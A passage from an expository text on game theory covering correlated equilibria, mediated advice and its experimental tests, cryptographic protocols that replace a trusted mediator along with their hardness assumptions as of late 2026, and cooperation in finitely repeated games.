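A head who hears "insist" knows that the other has heard "yield", so he gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by disobeying. If he hears "yield", there is a two-thirds chance that the other has also heard "yield", so obeying gives him an average of ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 2 = 4.67. Insisting gives him ⅔ × 7 + ⅓ × 0, which is also 4.67, so he gains nothing by disobeying.

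This lottery is a correlated equilibrium: a lottery over joint actions in which each player learns only his own part and gains nothing by disobeying. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. To check a lottery, take each action *a* that the mediator might recommend to a player and each alternative *b*, and require that

Σ p(*a*, *s*) × [u(*a*, *s*) − u(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0.

Here *s* runs over everything the mediator might recommend to the other players, p is the chance of that draw and u is the player's payoff. The department heads have two such conditions each:

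- After "yield": ½ × (6 − 7) + ¼ × (2 − 0) = 0.
- After "insist": ¼ × (7 − 6) + 0 × (0 − 2) = ¼.

The first condition holds with equality, and 5.25 is the highest equal payoff that any correlated equilibrium of this game can give. Aumann's example draws the three outcomes with equal chances and gives each head only 5, but a head who hears "yield" then strictly prefers to obey, since obeying gives an expected payoff of 4 and disobeying gives 3.5.

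In the 1974 definition, players could learn more about the draw than their own part. Aumann later showed that if players would obey a lottery with this extra information, they would also obey it knowing only their own parts.

### Publishing the draw

Suppose the mediator announces the whole draw to both heads. They still obey when the mediator tells one to insist and the other to yield. But when the draw is "both yield", each knows the other is about to yield, so he insists. Compared with insisting, obeying "yield" leaves a head 1 worse off if the other yields and 2 better off if the other insists. He was willing to obey only because he didn't know which case he was in, just as the umbrella seller kept to his agreement only while he didn't know the weather.

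The same thing happens in any game that people play once without binding contracts. After a public announcement, all the players have the same information, apart from any coins they toss privately, so they must play an ordinary equilibrium, known as a Nash equilibrium. A mediator who gives advice publicly can only select one of these equilibria or draw lots among them. In the department heads' game, the three equilibria give the pair a total of 9, 9 and 9.33, so the best equal payoff falls to 4.67 each, which they could have had without a mediator.

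Public advice is still useful where the problem is choosing between equilibria. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, use the example of a signal at a crossroads. A driver who sees red knows that the other driver sees green, and both want to obey.

If the whole draw leaks to A while B sees only his own part, A insists whenever the draw is "both yield". A's average payoff rises to 5.75 and B's falls to 3.25. B can't protect himself even if he knows about the leak, because when he hears "yield" he can be sure that A will insist, and yielding then gives him 2 instead of nothing. Each head would therefore pay up to 0.5 to see the draw, but if both saw it, the advantage of having a mediator would disappear.

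### Whether people obey

Standard theory predicts that advice works only if it fits the players' interests, as Kuang (2007) notes. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested this with 192 subjects. In their version of the game, each player got 7 if both yielded and nothing if both insisted. If only one insisted, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Everyone played 20 rounds with private advice and 20 without, against changing opponents, and knew the probabilities used to generate the advice.

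When the advice was a correlated equilibrium that improved on the ordinary equilibria, subjects followed it 73 percent of the time. If they had ignored it and mixed their actions as in the ordinary equilibrium, they would have matched it 53 percent of the time. In another group, the advice told both players to yield in 80 percent of draws. This would have paid more if everyone had obeyed, but anyone told to yield could gain by insisting. Subjects followed this advice 60 percent of the time overall and 51 percent in the last five rounds.

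A third group received a correlated equilibrium that was worse for both players than the ordinary ones. The mediator sometimes told both to insist, yet each player would lose by disobeying alone. Subjects followed this advice only 54 percent of the time. The inequalities don't guarantee that a correlated equilibrium is good for the players, and it is always another equilibrium for both to ignore the mediator. *Coordination via correlation* makes the related point that a larger set of equilibria makes it harder to settle on one.

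The good private advice barely raised earnings. Subjects averaged 5.39 points without advice and 5.44 with it, and would have averaged 6.33 if everyone had followed it. The highest average, 5.65, came from advice that recommended only the two unequal outcomes. That advice is effectively public, because each player can infer the other's part from his own. The differences between the kinds of advice weren't statistically significant, but they don't suggest that privacy raised earnings.

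*Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) compared public and private advice in a game where either kind would pay 14 if everyone obeyed. Subjects followed the public advice 78 percent of the time and the private advice 72 percent, a difference that wasn't significant. The difference was significant for advice to yield, which they followed 88 percent of the time when it was public and 75 percent when it was private. A player publicly told to yield knows that insisting will cause a clash, while one told privately may hope that the other is yielding too.

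Players also have to trust one another to follow the advice. In Cason and Sharma's *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, subjects were reluctant to follow some of the experimenters' private recommendations when they played against other people, but followed them when they played against robots that always obeyed. They did so even when another person received the robot's earnings, so they had hesitated because they doubted the other player would obey, not because they resented unequal payoffs.

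Designing good advice is also difficult. Anufriev and colleagues asked subjects to write the lottery themselves, for perfectly rational robots. In two versions of Chicken, more than 90 percent of subjects wrote a lottery that the robots would obey, but only 18 percent in one version and 30 percent in the other found the best fair one.

### Getting people to try something new

A recommender can also hide what earlier users found. Each visitor to a town wants the best restaurant tonight and would rather let others try the unknown ones. If everyone can read all the reviews, people may settle on the first decent place and never learn that another is better.

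*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) gives an example with two options. The first is worth between −1 and 5 and the second between −5 and 5, with every value in each range equally likely. Each option is worth the same to everyone who tries it. People choose once each, one after another, and know their place in the queue. The first person takes the first option because its average value is 2, while the second option's is 0.

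If the result is public, the second person tries the second option only if the first was worth less than 0, which happens one time in six. Otherwise nobody ever tries it. Suppose instead that only a recommender sees the result, and recommends the second option to the second person whenever the first was worth less than 1. A person who gets this advice knows only that the first option is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The second option is also worth 0 on average, so he has no reason to refuse. The chance that the second option is tested doubles to one in three.

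On these figures, the second person expects 2.00 instead of the 2.08 he would get with full information. Everyone after him expects 2.42 instead of 2.25, even if nobody else is used as a tester. The recommender can also use the third person as a tester. It sends him to the second option either because a test has shown that option to be better or because he is to test it himself. He can't tell which, so the chance that it has already proved better makes the recommendation worth following. After a handful of people, the recommender knows both values whenever it needs to, and everyone else gets the better option, worth 2.60 on average. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of testers stays below a fixed limit however long the queue is.

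The president of Waze, a navigation app, reportedly admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road precisely because it has no information about that road. If drivers could see that the road was untested, most would presumably leave the testing to someone else.

### Roads better left off the map

Navigation apps also tell drivers about roads they didn't know. In 1968, Dietrich Braess showed that opening a new road can make every journey slower, because drivers pick their own quickest routes without counting the delay they cause others. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) shows that telling some drivers about an existing road can do the same.

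In one of their examples, restated here in drivers and minutes, 4,250 people travel between the same two places. They can go through a town or use a direct road, which takes 10 minutes for every thousand drivers on it.

| Road | Minutes, with *x* thousand drivers | Who knows it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Direct road | 10*x* | Everyone |
| Quick road into town | 5*x* | 1,000 locals |
| Slow road into town | 7.5 + 10*x* | 3,250 commuters |
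| Narrow road out of town | 13.3*x* | 3,250 commuters |
| Wide road out of town | 20 | 1,000 locals |

At first the locals all go through the town on their two roads, while 750 commuters use the other two and 2,500 take the direct road. Every journey takes 25 minutes. Then an app shows the commuters the quick road into town. Some 1,500 of them now use it and leave by the narrow road, which was already the worst bottleneck. The extra traffic pushes the locals off the quick road and onto the direct one, so nobody uses the wide road. Every driver now takes 27.5 minutes, including the commuters who received the information.

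No single commuter can undo this by forgetting the road. The commuters would all gain by agreeing not to use it, but at the old traffic levels any one of them would save time by breaking the agreement.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox is impossible only in networks made of sections joined end to end, where every route through a section includes a road that no other route uses. Few real networks look like this. In any other network, the paradox occurs for some combination of road speeds, but the proof doesn't show how often it occurs in real traffic. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) finds that the paradox cannot occur in ring-shaped networks and that, under another definition of performance, it cannot occur in any network.

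### Testing the inspector

Private instructions can also keep an inspector honest. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to pay someone for checking on others when only he knows whether he has checked. In a 2010 version of the paper, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. Bob will invent a mismatch if she pays him a bonus for finding one, and he won't bother to check if she pays him the same whatever he reports.

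Ann solves this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob knows the rule but not whether she took money that night, so he has to count the money.

The general version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. Effort costs each of them 1. The owner tells Friday to work 90 percent of the time and secretly tells him to shirk the other 10 percent. When the owner asks Robinson to check, the owner pays Robinson 1.11 for correctly reporting ordered work and 10 for correctly reporting ordered shirking. If Robinson checks, he always gets paid, 2 on average, and keeps 1 after the cost of his effort. If he guesses without checking, he also gets 1 on average, whichever guess he makes, so he has no reason to skip the check. Friday doesn't know whether Robinson is watching.

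If Robinson learned Friday's instruction, he could collect the reward of 2 without monitoring, and Rahman acknowledges that Friday can simply tell him. Keeping quiet is an equilibrium, but the contract gives them no positive reason to do so. The owner also loses some of Friday's work by ordering him to shirk. He can order less shirking, but must then offer Robinson a larger reward for catching it.

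Airport security uses the same method. American inspectors may see an image of a bomb superimposed on their screens, or meet a tester carrying a hidden weapon. The quality of these checks depends on what the testers plant. GAO, the US government's audit office, found in *Aviation Security* (2019) that the two offices running the checks didn't fully document why they chose their test scenarios.

### A mediator who lies

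Players who see only their own part can't check what the mediator told the others. Suppose the department heads' mediator secretly favours A and always tells him to insist and B to yield. B gets 2 every time instead of 5.25 on average, yet obeying is still his best choice each time. If they play repeatedly, B can look for bias by counting how often he is told to yield. An honest mediator would tell him to insist in a quarter of draws, and so would have only a 0.3 percent chance of telling him to yield 20 times in a row. If they play only once, B has no such evidence.

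A kind mediator might also be tempted to lie by always telling both heads to yield. Each would get 6 for as long as they both believed in the announced lottery, but they would soon notice that nobody ever heard "insist", and each would then start insisting. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, subjects who openly received over-generous advice also followed it less as they gained experience.

None of these schemes requires a lie, however. The department heads know the odds, Bob knows that Ann sometimes takes money, and in the model of Kremer and colleagues, users know the rule the recommender has committed to. The mediator has to hide the draw or the history, but it can publish the rule. It can also publish the draw once everyone has acted, when doing so can no longer affect that round. Rahman likewise assumes that the owner's secret instructions can be verified, since otherwise Ann could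 deny taking the money and refuse to pay Bob.

Later disclosure exposes a mediator who gave the two heads inconsistent instructions, but it doesn't prove that a single draw was random, or that A didn't see it early. A recommender with interests of its own is also hard to audit. When an app sends a visitor to an untested restaurant, he can't tell whether he is helping later visitors or whether the owner paid for the recommendation. If no outsider is trustworthy enough, the players may be able to use cryptography to draw the lots among themselves.

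## Replacing the trusted mediator with cryptography

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) shows how two players can exchange encrypted messages before a game to draw the private advice a mediator would have given them. Each player learns only their own advice. The method works for any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, and neither player has to trust the other or an outsider.

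### The two-player protocol

The department heads can write their mediator's lottery as a public list of four rows, with A's action first: (yield, yield) twice, (yield, insist) once and (insist, yield) once. Picking a row at random gives the same odds as before. The hard part is picking one so that A sees only the first entry and B only the second.

A first creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a secret key, which he needs to decrypt. Each encryption uses fresh random numbers, so two encryptions of "yield" look unrelated. The heads then take four steps:

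1. A shuffles the rows, encrypts all eight entries separately and sends them to B in the new order. B can't read any of them.
2. B picks a row at random. He re-encrypts its first entry, which makes it look new without changing the action inside, and sends it back.
3. A decrypts this entry and learns his own action. He can't tell which row it came from.
4. A reveals the second entry of every row, still in shuffled order, with the random numbers he used to encrypt them. B looks up his row, checks that those numbers reproduce what A sent in step 1, and learns his own action.

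If A reads "yield", his entry could have come from any of three rows, and B also yields in two of them. A therefore thinks B will yield with probability two thirds, as he would after hearing "yield" from the mediator. B sees all four second entries, but he already knew that three are "yield" and one is "insist".

The draw is random as long as either A shuffles at random or B picks his row at random, so neither head can rig it alone. This removes the danger of a biased mediator.

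ElGamal encryption, one of the schemes that Dodis and colleagues suggest, lets B re-encrypt a message he can't read. A publishes a number *g* and a second number *h* = *g*ˣ, where *x* is his secret key. To encrypt a message *m*, he picks a random number *r* and computes

(*g*ʳ, *m* × *h*ʳ).

B picks his own random number *s* and multiplies the first part by *g*ˢ and the second by *h*ˢ. This gives (*g*ʳ⁺ˢ, *m* × *h*ʳ⁺ˢ), another ordinary encryption of *m*. A raises the first part to the power *x*, which gives *h*ʳ⁺ˢ, and divides the second part by the result to recover *m*.

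The arithmetic keeps only remainders, which in this toy example are taken after division by 23. Let *g* = 2 and *x* = 6, so that *h* = 18, and let 4 stand for "yield". Encrypting with *r* = 3 gives (8, 6), and re-encrypting with *s* = 5 gives (3, 18), which still decrypts to 4. B could find *x* here by trying eleven values, but real systems have far too many values to try.

### Cheats and quitters

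A could cheat by encrypting four copies of (insist, yield), and B could ignore the list and send back his own encryption of "yield". Each head must therefore prove that he did his step correctly. A uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the other player that a claim is true without revealing anything else. B can use a slightly weaker kind of proof. Dodis and colleagues fit the whole exchange, including the proofs, into five messages.

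The proofs expose a cheat, but they can't exclude him from the game that follows, where both heads still have to yield or insist. The honest player therefore punishes him by holding him to his minmax payoff, the lowest payoff one player can force on the other. That payoff is 2 in this game, because if B insists, A can do no better than yield.

The same punishment deters a player from quitting. A learns his action in step 3, before B learns his, so he could stop there and leave B without advice. Early stopping is a serious problem in ordinary cryptography, but here A would lose by it. He expects 4.67 if he continues after reading "yield" and 7 after reading "insist", compared with 2 if he quits. Dodis and colleagues prove that following the advice in a correlated equilibrium always gives a player at least his minmax payoff, because obeying is a best reply to what he expects the other player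 to do, and a best reply always gives at least that much.

The only cheating that could pay is therefore to follow every step and try to learn more from the messages than one should.

### Why computing power must be limited

B holds A's whole encrypted list after step 1. If the encryption were weak, or if B had unlimited computing power, he could decrypt the list and exploit A as if the whole draw had leaked to him. A couldn't do the same to B in either case, because the re-encrypted entry contains no information about which row it came from.

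The mathematician Imre Bárány showed that two players with unlimited computing power cannot replace the mediator just by talking to each other, however clever the conversation. Both hear everything that either says, and given all of that, whatever A still keeps private is statistically independent of whatever B keeps private. Their actions can then be linked only through what they both know, so they can do no better than the 4.67 each that public advice gives. Encryption avoids this limit because the messages contain the draw, but neither player can work it out in time.

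A player might still guess the secret key, so Dodis and colleagues settle for a computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player with realistic computing power can gain more than a negligible amount by departing from the plan.

### Using other people instead of encryption

Two colleagues with no stake in the fund, C and D, can replace encryption. C shuffles the four rows and gives A only the first entries and B only the second entries, both in the shuffled order. D picks a row number and tells it to A and B, who each look up their own action. C doesn't know the row number and D doesn't know the order, so neither learns the advice. More computing power wouldn't help A learn B's advice, because he never receives B's entries in any form.

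This simple scheme fails if C lies or tells A the order. Bárány's 1992 protocol guards against a single cheating player, but it needs at least four people, even for a two-player game. Françoise Forges extended the approach to more kinds of games, including those with private information, again with four or more players. Elchanan Ben-Porath reduced the number to three in 2003, but his players need a punishment to fall back on. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) notes that this punishment has to be a Nash equilibrium.

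Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) asked how many players it takes to resist groups of cheats. They allowed up to *k* players to collude for gain and up to *t* others to behave in any way, because their machines are faulty or nobody knows what they want. The colluders must be unable to gain, and the *t* players must be unable to harm the rest. The colluders may also be one person who has hijacked several machines on a network. Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* lists the thresholds. The last column below gives the smallest group that can resist two colluders and one faulty player.

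| What the players can use | Players needed | With *k* = 2, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages only | More than 3*k* + 3*t* | 10 |
| Private messages, known payoffs and a punishment | More than 2*k* + 3*t* | 8 |
| Cryptography and verified public keys | More than *k* + *t* | 4 |

With one selfish player and no faulty ones, the three rows give four, three and two players, which match the results of Bárány, Ben-Porath, and Dodis and colleagues, respectively. Protocols in the last row only approximate the mediator, but the players can make the error as small as they like.

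Without verified keys, cryptography can't in general replace the mediator when there are *k* + 3*t* players or fewer (five in the example), even if the players have a punishment available. A faulty player can tell different players different things, and the others can't prove who lied if they can't check signatures.

These numbers assume that messages arrive on time, so that silence means refusal. On a real network, a message may be late. If the connection fails in step 3 and each head blames the other, both insist and get nothing. In *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018), Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern found that more than 4(*k* + *t*) players, or 13 in the example, are enough when delays are unlimited. Geffner and Halpern later proved that no smaller number works in general. The group needs to be larger because a faulty player may never send anything, so the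 others can't wait for everyone. They have to go ahead after hearing from most of the group, and the players they leave out may be honest ones with slow connections.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

B's threat to insist if A quits is believable, because insisting is B's best reply once A gives in. In other games, a punishment may hurt the person who carries it out. Suppose B could deter A from quitting only by threatening to close the fund, which would leave both with nothing. Once A had quit, B would rather take what money he could get, and A would know this. Game theorists call this an empty threat.

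Dodis and colleagues said they could avoid empty threats for every "interesting" correlated equilibrium payoff, but later work found the problem harder. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* modified their protocol to remove empty threats for one class of correlated equilibria. In 2013, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen proved in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

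Larger groups can avoid this difficulty. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that a group of more than 3*k* players can achieve by talking among themselves whatever they could achieve with a mediator in a sequential equilibrium, even if up to *k* of them collude. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's plan is the best one at every stage, including after someone has cheated. The proof covers lotteries whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers, as the department heads' are.

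### Collusion through the protocol

A mediator who speaks to each player separately also keeps the players from talking to each other. A protocol that replaces the mediator has them exchange messages, which lets colluders communicate. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* points out that players can't replace a mediator by talking among themselves if communication within a coalition would break the equilibrium. Rahman's inspection scheme has this weakness, since Friday can reveal his instruction to Robinson.

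Restricting the players to the protocol's official messages wouldn't fully solve this, because those messages contain random numbers that the sender chooses. To pass a secret "yes" or "no" to an accomplice, a player can re-encrypt an entry until its last binary digit is 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", which takes two tries on average. With enough messages, he could send any information this way. Each message is still a valid encryption, and its proof still passes verification, because the proof doesn't show that he chose his numbers at random.

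### The hardness assumptions in December 2026

With ElGamal encryption, the protocol's security depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption that someone who sees *g*, *g*ˣ and *g*ʳ can't tell *g*ˣʳ from a random element of the same group. An attacker who could compute *g*ˣʳ could easily tell them apart, and one who could solve the discrete logarithm problem, finding *x* from *g*ˣ, could compute *g*ˣʳ.

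*A Little Advice Suffices* (Zhou, 2026) proves that computing *g*ˣʳ is essentially as hard as finding *x* in any group with a prime number of elements. The proof gives the attacker a short hint that depends only on the number of elements and is less than a kilobyte for a 256-bit group. This supports one step of the security argument, but the protocol needs the decisional version of the problem, telling *g*ˣʳ from a random element, to be hard. That can be much easier, since there is a quick way to do it on some special elliptic curves where nobody knows how to find *x*.

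ElGamal can run on elliptic curves, and most systems based on these curves use 256-bit keys. As of 5 December 2026, nobody had published a practical attack on such keys, but there were serious signs that an unpublished one existed. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing systems at risk. The agency did not name the companies or the algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) noted that the agency's list of algorithms to look for includes the common 256-bit curves but not RSA, an older system based on factoring. He inferred that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

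Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, reports a more precise rumour that a new algorithm lowers the strength of a 256-bit curve from 128 bits to about 85, which would make an attack several trillion times easier. He estimates that breaking a key might still cost around $100 million. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

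The published results are less alarming for keys of this size. In late November, Liu, Zhang and Ren presented a discrete logarithm algorithm for elliptic curves that requires work growing more slowly with key size than the standard attack does. The Japanese engineer 菅野 (Kanno), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through the algorithm for a common 256-bit curve and found that one step alone would take far more work than the entire standard attack. The algorithm builds on OpenAI's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026), Dias and Lima calculated that one version of OpenAI's method is guaranteed to beat trying every possibility only when the size of the input, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

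If the curves fail, the players can switch to another encryption scheme. The general theorem of Dodis and colleagues requires only that some secure two-party protocol exists. They also suggest Goldwasser-Micali encryption, which depends on a problem related to factoring, but a large quantum computer would break both it and ElGamal. Encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

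Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattice encryption on 30 November, but it would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The US standards institute, NIST (2026), said three days later that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Its lattice standard for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, can't directly replace ElGamal, because it is designed to resist tampering with encrypted messages and B has to be able to re-encrypt one. The players would therefore need a different lattice scheme.

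The department heads' advice also needs much less protection than a state secret. It has to stay hidden only until both heads have acted, so an attack that takes a year is harmless if A makes a new key for each game. B gains 0.5 by reading A's advice, about a tenth of the 5.25 he gets by playing fairly. At Cook's price of $100 million, breaking a key would be worthwhile only if B expected to earn more than about $1 billion by playing fairly in the games that used it.

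### Reading a player's memory

If B gets hold of A's secret key, he can decrypt the list and see what A will do without having to break the encryption. If A finds out which row B picked, he can likewise work out what B will do, because he remembers how he shuffled the rows. After the protocol ends, each player's advice also stays in his memory until he acts, and anyone who can look there can read it without a key.

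Encryption protects the messages between the players, but each player has to protect his own memory. People do this without effort, but a program may be unable to, since whoever controls the computer it runs on can usually inspect or copy its memory. Knowing a program's code doesn't reveal its advice if the program draws its random numbers later and keeps them where the other player can't look, such as in sealed hardware. But if both players can read each other's memory, neither has any private advice, and the department heads are back to 4.67 each.

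## Not knowing a partner's type, the last round or one's place in line

The partners in the workshop worked because a cheat always had future income to lose. Now suppose that they can see each other's conduct but both know the workshop will close after 100 weeks. As before, working costs a partner 0.5 and brings the other 1.5, so if only one works, the worker loses 0.5 and the shirker earns 1.5.

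In week 100 both shirk, because there is no later week to punish anyone in. In week 99 they know they will both shirk next week whatever they do now, so they shirk then too. The same reasoning applies to week 98 and every week before it, and they end up with nothing instead of 100 each. For cooperation to unravel back to the first week, the closing date and both partners' selfishness must be common knowledge. It isn't enough for each partner to know them privately.

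People don't reason this way at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose with practice. Subjects gradually learned to cooperate up to some round and then defect. Once they had learned this, the first defection came earlier from game to game, but the change was so slow that some cooperation survived in simulations even after long experience.

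### A partner who might be a reciprocator

A small doubt about one partner's type can stop the unravelling even among perfect reasoners, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose partner B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that partner A is a reciprocator, who works in the first week and then copies whatever B did the week before. In fact A is selfish. He can keep B in doubt or give himself away:

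1. If A shirks just after B has worked, B knows that A is selfish, because a reciprocator would have worked. Cooperation then unravels, so A gets at most 1.5 this week and nothing afterwards.
2. While B is in doubt, he can work until A first shirks and then shirk for good. With *n* weeks left, this earns him *n* if A is a reciprocator and loses him at most 0.5 if A is selfish. B can therefore expect at least 0.1*n* − 0.5.
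3. If A imitates a reciprocator, his total never differs from B's by more than 2. His future is therefore also worth an amount that grows with *n*.
4. With 100 weeks left, A can expect at least 6.3 from working, even on the worst assumptions at each step, and at most 1.5 from shirking.

With these payoffs, A imitates a reciprocator as long as more than 52 weeks remain. If we leave out equilibria that the partners could improve on together, neither shirks before the last 53 weeks, however long the partnership lasts. In a 1,000-week partnership, both work for at least the first 947 weeks. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

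If someone announced at the start that A was selfish, both partners would shirk from the first week. Cooperation might survive if only B were told. If A isn't sure that B knows, he still imitates a reciprocator, hoping to deceive B, and B pretends to be deceived because that benefits him too. Cooperation can survive even when A knows that B knows, provided B isn't sure that A knows this.

Only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. Suppose B suspects only that A enjoys working when B works, and everyone knows that B is selfish. Cooperation then unravels as before. If each suspects this of the other, they can cooperate until near the end, but shirking throughout is also an equilibrium. In other games, a little doubt can do harm. Rasmusen (2017), in *Incomplete Information in Repeated Coordination Games*, considers players who might be able to make only one move. This possibility helps two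 players who want the same outcome to reach it. But it can disrupt coordination between a couple who want to spend the evening together and disagree about where, because it eliminates the equilibria in which they reliably go to one place.

### Letting reciprocators find one another

Announcing types would also tell people whom they can trust. The ten-round game in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) lets us compare this gain with the loss. In each round, one player moves first and the other responds. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the other player gets nothing.

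If there is a 10 percent chance that the second player is a reciprocator, the first player always cooperates in the first six rounds, and a selfish second player always does in the first five. After that, each cooperates with some probability until one of them defects. The table gives their average totals.

| | Types hidden | Types announced |
|---|---|---|
| First player with a selfish partner | 57 | 40 |
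| Selfish second player | 63 | 40 |
| First player with a reciprocator | 62 | 70 |
| Reciprocator | 62 | 70 |

Reciprocators gain 8 from the announcement of types, but they are rare. Before meeting a partner, a first player expects a payoff of about 58 if types stay hidden and 43 if someone announces them.

The announcement works better in short games. With four rounds or fewer, a 10 percent chance is too small for the first player to risk cooperating, so selfish players lose nothing from an announcement and reciprocators gain trust. It also works better if first players can choose their partners and there are enough reciprocators for all of them, because every first player can then earn 70.

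Cox and colleagues tested how revealing players' types affected cooperation among 264 students. Each student played five ten-round games against different opponents, without knowing that anyone would later see the record, and then five more against new opponents. In some sessions, first players in the later games could see the second player's record from the earlier ones. First players cooperated 60.9 percent of the time in these sessions and 53.4 percent in the others. Second players were willing to return cooperation 73.1 percent of the time when their records were visible and 67.5 percent when they weren't.

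These increases weren't significant on a two-sided test, but there was no sign of the collapse that the theory predicts when records expose selfish players. First players became more trusting when they saw good records, but no less trusting when they saw bad ones. Among first players who had usually opened by defecting, 19 of the 26 who could then see records usually opened by cooperating, compared with 10 of the 31 who couldn't. The experiment probably understates what reciprocators could gain, since nobody could choose a partner. But a record of five games is weaker evidence of someone's type than an announcement that makes it common knowledge.

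Reciprocators were also much more common than one in ten. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller) reports steady cooperation through 200 single-round games among subjects who could not build a reputation. Other cooperators only imitate reciprocators. *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2012) describes an experiment in which subjects could choose one action for the last round and another for earlier rounds. According to Cox and colleagues, between a third and two thirds of the second players who cooperated were protecting a reputation. Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1996) concluded that neither altruism nor reputation alone could explain what their subjects did.

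Cox and colleagues also describe a 1988 experiment by Camerer and Weigelt, who gave a few second players a financial reason to cooperate. First players behaved as if another 17 percent of second players would cooperate without one, and this figure also predicted behaviour well in new sessions where no second player had that incentive. But when Neral and Ochs changed the payoffs in a similar game, subjects responded in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. The idea that people imitate reciprocators therefore has better support than the exact equilibrium.

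### A last round that isn't common knowledge

The partners can also avoid unravelling if they don't know when the workshop will close. If every week has the same small chance of being the last, they have no final week to reason back from. Samuelson showed in 1987 that some cooperation is possible when the number of rounds isn't common knowledge. Neyman (1999) proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma When the Number of Stages Is Not Commonly Known* that a very small departure from common knowledge is enough.

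Cooperation can survive even when partners know that the end is near, provided they know it privately. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi 2024), each partner knows when he will leave but not when the other will, and the partnership ends at the first departure. A partner shirks in his own last week. Working the week before lowers his payoff by 0.5, but if the other partner is due to leave later than he is, she will then work in his last week, which raises his payoff by 1.5. He therefore works in his second-to-last week if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that she is due to leave later. If both dates were public, cooperation would unravel.

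Partners often leave for the same reason, such as the end of a big contract. Salmi assumes that their departure dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent. With the workshop's payoffs, the simple agreement to work until one's last week holds only if α is below one half. Above that, a partner about to leave thinks the other is probably about to leave too.

Salmi's main result is that cooperation remains possible for any α below 1. Each partner always works until a fixed number of weeks before they are due to leave, then starts to shirk at random. Each week that one partner keeps working makes it less likely that both are leaving together, which gives the other a reason to continue. In a long partnership, this final phase is a negligible share of the time.

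In a variant, a single event closes the workshop, and each partner has a 90 percent chance of privately learning the date. With the workshop's payoffs, a partner who knows the date is still certain to work until the last five weeks, or the last nine if the chance of learning it is 99 percent. A public announcement of the date would end cooperation at once.

Salmi suggests that firms planning a reorganisation should tell workers about it privately. This might not help if colleagues learn one another's dates over time, because the final phase could then grow to fill much of the partnership.

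Laboratory evidence on uncertain endings is mixed. Normann and Wallace (2012), as summarised by Cox and colleagues, found no significant difference in cooperation between games with known, random and ambiguous endings. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, told one player the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. Both players knew that the game would end and that the other knew this, but the last round wasn't common knowledge. Cooperation broke down closer to the end than in games with a publicly known last round, as the theory suggests.

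In another experiment, Bruttel let subjects choose not to learn how long the game would last. Pairs who didn't know avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle. The decline was worse when subjects didn't know that their partner had also wanted to remain ignorant.

### A place in the line

Ignorance can also help people who each act only once. In *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018), *n* people decide one after another whether to keep 1 unit or give it to a common fund. The fund multiplies the total by *r* and divides it equally among everyone. Since *r* is less than *n*, each giver gets back less than 1 unit from his own gift.

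Nobody in a line of *n* people knows his place, but each person sees what the one before him did. Suppose everyone gives unless the person before him kept his unit. Someone who sees a gift knows that everyone before him gave and that he isn't first. He is equally likely to be in any place from the second to the last, so on average *n*/2 people have given before him.

If he gives, everyone after him gives too, and he ends up with *r* − 1. If he keeps his unit, so does everyone after him, and he gets his share of the earlier gifts, which is (*r*/*n*) × (*n*/2) = *r*/2. He therefore gives if

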